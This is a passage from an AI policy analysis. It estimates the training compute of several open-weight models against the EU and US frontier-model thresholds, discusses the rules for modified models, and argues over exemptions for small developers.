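training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model performs about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Inactive parameters don't count because the model doesn't use them for that token.

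| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate | Share of EU threshold | Share of US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% | 1.3% |
| Beam, pretraining only | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3.3% |
| Inkling, pretraining only | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 111% | 11% |

The inputs come from the companies themselves. The figures for Trinity Large are from Sirovatka and colleagues, those for Beam are from the *Beam Model Technical Report*, and those for Inkling are from Thinking Machines Lab's launch post.

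Trinity Large is clearly below both thresholds. VentureBeat reports that the training run took 33 days on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips. If each chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed. The formula's estimate is a tenth of that, which implies that the chips averaged about 10% of their maximum speed. This is low but possible, since chips lose time moving data and restarting after faults. Even at 50%, the run would have used only 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

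The EU also counts computing that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. Trinity's dataset included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, and generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the model that generated them had 100 billion active parameters, this would add about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and Trinity Large would still be far below the EU threshold.

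### Why Inkling is hard to place

Inkling's estimate is only 11% above the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and the formula's error is likely larger than that. The total would fall below the threshold if about 4 billion of the model's 41 billion active parameters required little arithmetic. For example, developers often count the parameters in the table where a model looks up each input token, even though the lookup takes almost no computation. The Commission's guidelines accept an error of 30% in a developer's own estimate, which here would mean a range from 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁵.

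Most of the estimate's other omissions would raise the total. The 45 trillion tokens cover only pretraining, so the estimate excludes reinforcement learning and other later training. The formula also leaves out the extra computation for long texts. Inkling is therefore more likely above the threshold than below it. Thinking Machines Lab could settle the question by publishing a figure for training compute, but its model card doesn't include one.

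Inkling is very unlikely to be a frontier model under the American laws. To qualify, its later training would have had to use about eight times as much computing as its pretraining. Inkling-Small is probably below the EU threshold. With 12 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 139 trillion pretraining tokens to reach that threshold, three times as many as Inkling used.

### Adding Beam's reinforcement learning

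The pretraining estimate for Beam leaves out an unusually large amount of later training. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips for four weeks, more chips than it used for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that succeed.

Reflection's report uses a maximum speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. That is close to the 2.5 × 10¹⁵ that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives from NVIDIA's specifications for the related GB200. At full speed, the whole run would come to

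10,500 chips × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 2.42 million seconds ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁵.

Reflection reports that its chips ran at 21% of full speed during the steady part of Beam's pretraining, which took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips. Applying that rate to the full four weeks gives up to 7.0 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining, about twice the formula's estimate. The difference may be because the run was shorter or the chips were less busy for part of it. The table therefore gives totals with both pretraining figures.

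| Average use of the chips in reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Total, lower pretraining figure | Total, higher pretraining figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10% | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 21% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

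Beam crosses the EU threshold if the chips averaged more than about 12% of their maximum speed, using the lower pretraining figure, or a little over 5%, using the higher one. It stays below the American threshold in every row. The actual total could in principle exceed the last row, because the chips run faster with less precise numbers, which Reflection may have used for part of the work.

The number of attempts in Beam's training, a little over 100 million, provides a check that doesn't depend on chip speed. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes about six more, which for Beam comes to 1.9 × 10¹¹ operations per token. To bring the total to 10²⁶ operations, the attempts would have had to average about 5 million tokens each, five times the longest text Beam can process. To reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵, they would have had to average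 about 360,000 tokens with the lower pretraining figure, or 160,000 with the higher one. Those are long attempts even for a coding agent, so Beam could well be below the EU threshold.

Beam therefore still falls outside the American laws, but it may fall within the EU's systemic-risk rules. It is unconfirmed whether Reflection has published its total training compute or the average length of the attempts.

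### When a startup retrains someone else's model

Under SB 53, the total computing for a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing the company itself used, so a startup that lightly fine-tuned another company's frontier model would probably not become a frontier developer.

The original RAISE Act also covered some models trained on the output of a larger frontier model. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that this provision applied when the computing cost more than $5 million, and that California has no explicit equivalent. It is unconfirmed whether the provision survived the amendments.

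None of this affects the models that Deep Cogito and Nous Research have used so far. DeepSeek's V3-Base, the likely starting point for Cogito v2.1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on which Nous built its largest Hermes 4, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold but almost four times the EU's.

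Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Nous modified to make its largest Hermes 4 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Nous used about 89,000 chip-hours to train all three Hermes 4 models, or at most 7 × 10²³ operations if the chips were as fast as Reflection's. That is far too little for Nous to take on the EU's duties for its largest model, even though Llama 3.1 405B is above the systemic-risk threshold.

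Deep Cogito also built a 405-billion-parameter model on Llama. It has not disclosed how much computing it used, but it spent less than $3.5 million on its first eight models combined. If each chip cost $2 an hour and performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, that would buy at most 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, half of what the guidelines require. Its smaller models are harder to judge because the required amount is lower when the original model took less computing to train.

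The one-third rule spares companies a lot of paperwork for small modifications, which is reasonable when a bank adapts a model to its own products. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety, since removing refusals takes very little computing. Meta's duties concern the model it released, and Nous probably has none as a model provider, so probably nobody has to test the version that people download from Nous.

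### Should small developers be exempt?

Safety rules have fixed costs that weigh more on small companies. Arcee committed $20 million, almost half its total funding, to training Trinity Large. A safety team of five would have been a sixth of Arcee's staff. Vague rules add to the costs, because a small company may have to pay lawyers to find out what the rules require. Hochul objected to the first version of the RAISE Act partly because it imposed duties "without adequate specificity".

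Models trained with less compute tend to be weaker, so exempting them tends to exempt weaker models. Inkling trailed the best open models on most general benchmarks, and FutureSearch notes that Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. If heavier rules kept these companies from releasing models, many customers would switch to stronger Chinese models that are already available, and safety would improve little.

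These are good reasons to exempt Trinity Large from the heaviest duties, but they do not justify the revenue threshold. Revenue is a particularly bad measure of risk for open-weight models because companies give them away, so millions of people could download a model from a company that earns almost nothing.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can afford. Reflection raised money in March at a valuation of $25 billion, according to FutureSearch. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) reports that the company also has a multibillion-dollar computing deal with SpaceX. Running the 10,500 chips it used for Beam at 40% of their maximum speed, Reflection could pass 10²⁶ operations in about four months. It could easily pay for a full safety report, but California would require only the seven basic items until its revenue reached the law's threshold.

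The compute threshold is easier to defend, since a company can estimate its compute before training begins. But a model far below the threshold can still answer many questions correctly about a dangerous subject. Beam scored highest of 13 models on SecureBio's test of human pathogens, though even the highest estimate of its training compute is below the threshold in the American laws. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less compute, and a fixed threshold will miss more of them.

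The California Legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation.

A better rule would require some disclosure from everyone who releases a capable general-purpose model, and more work from companies with more resources. For a small developer, a page with a few hazard scores, a refusal rate and a list of untested risks would be enough. The rule could also require companies with Reflection's resources, whatever their revenue, to test their models with refusals removed and bring in outside evaluators.

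A law that required companies to publish only the results they already had would give them a reason not to test. To avoid this, the law would need to name a minimum set of tests, and someone would have to update that set as models became able to pass them.
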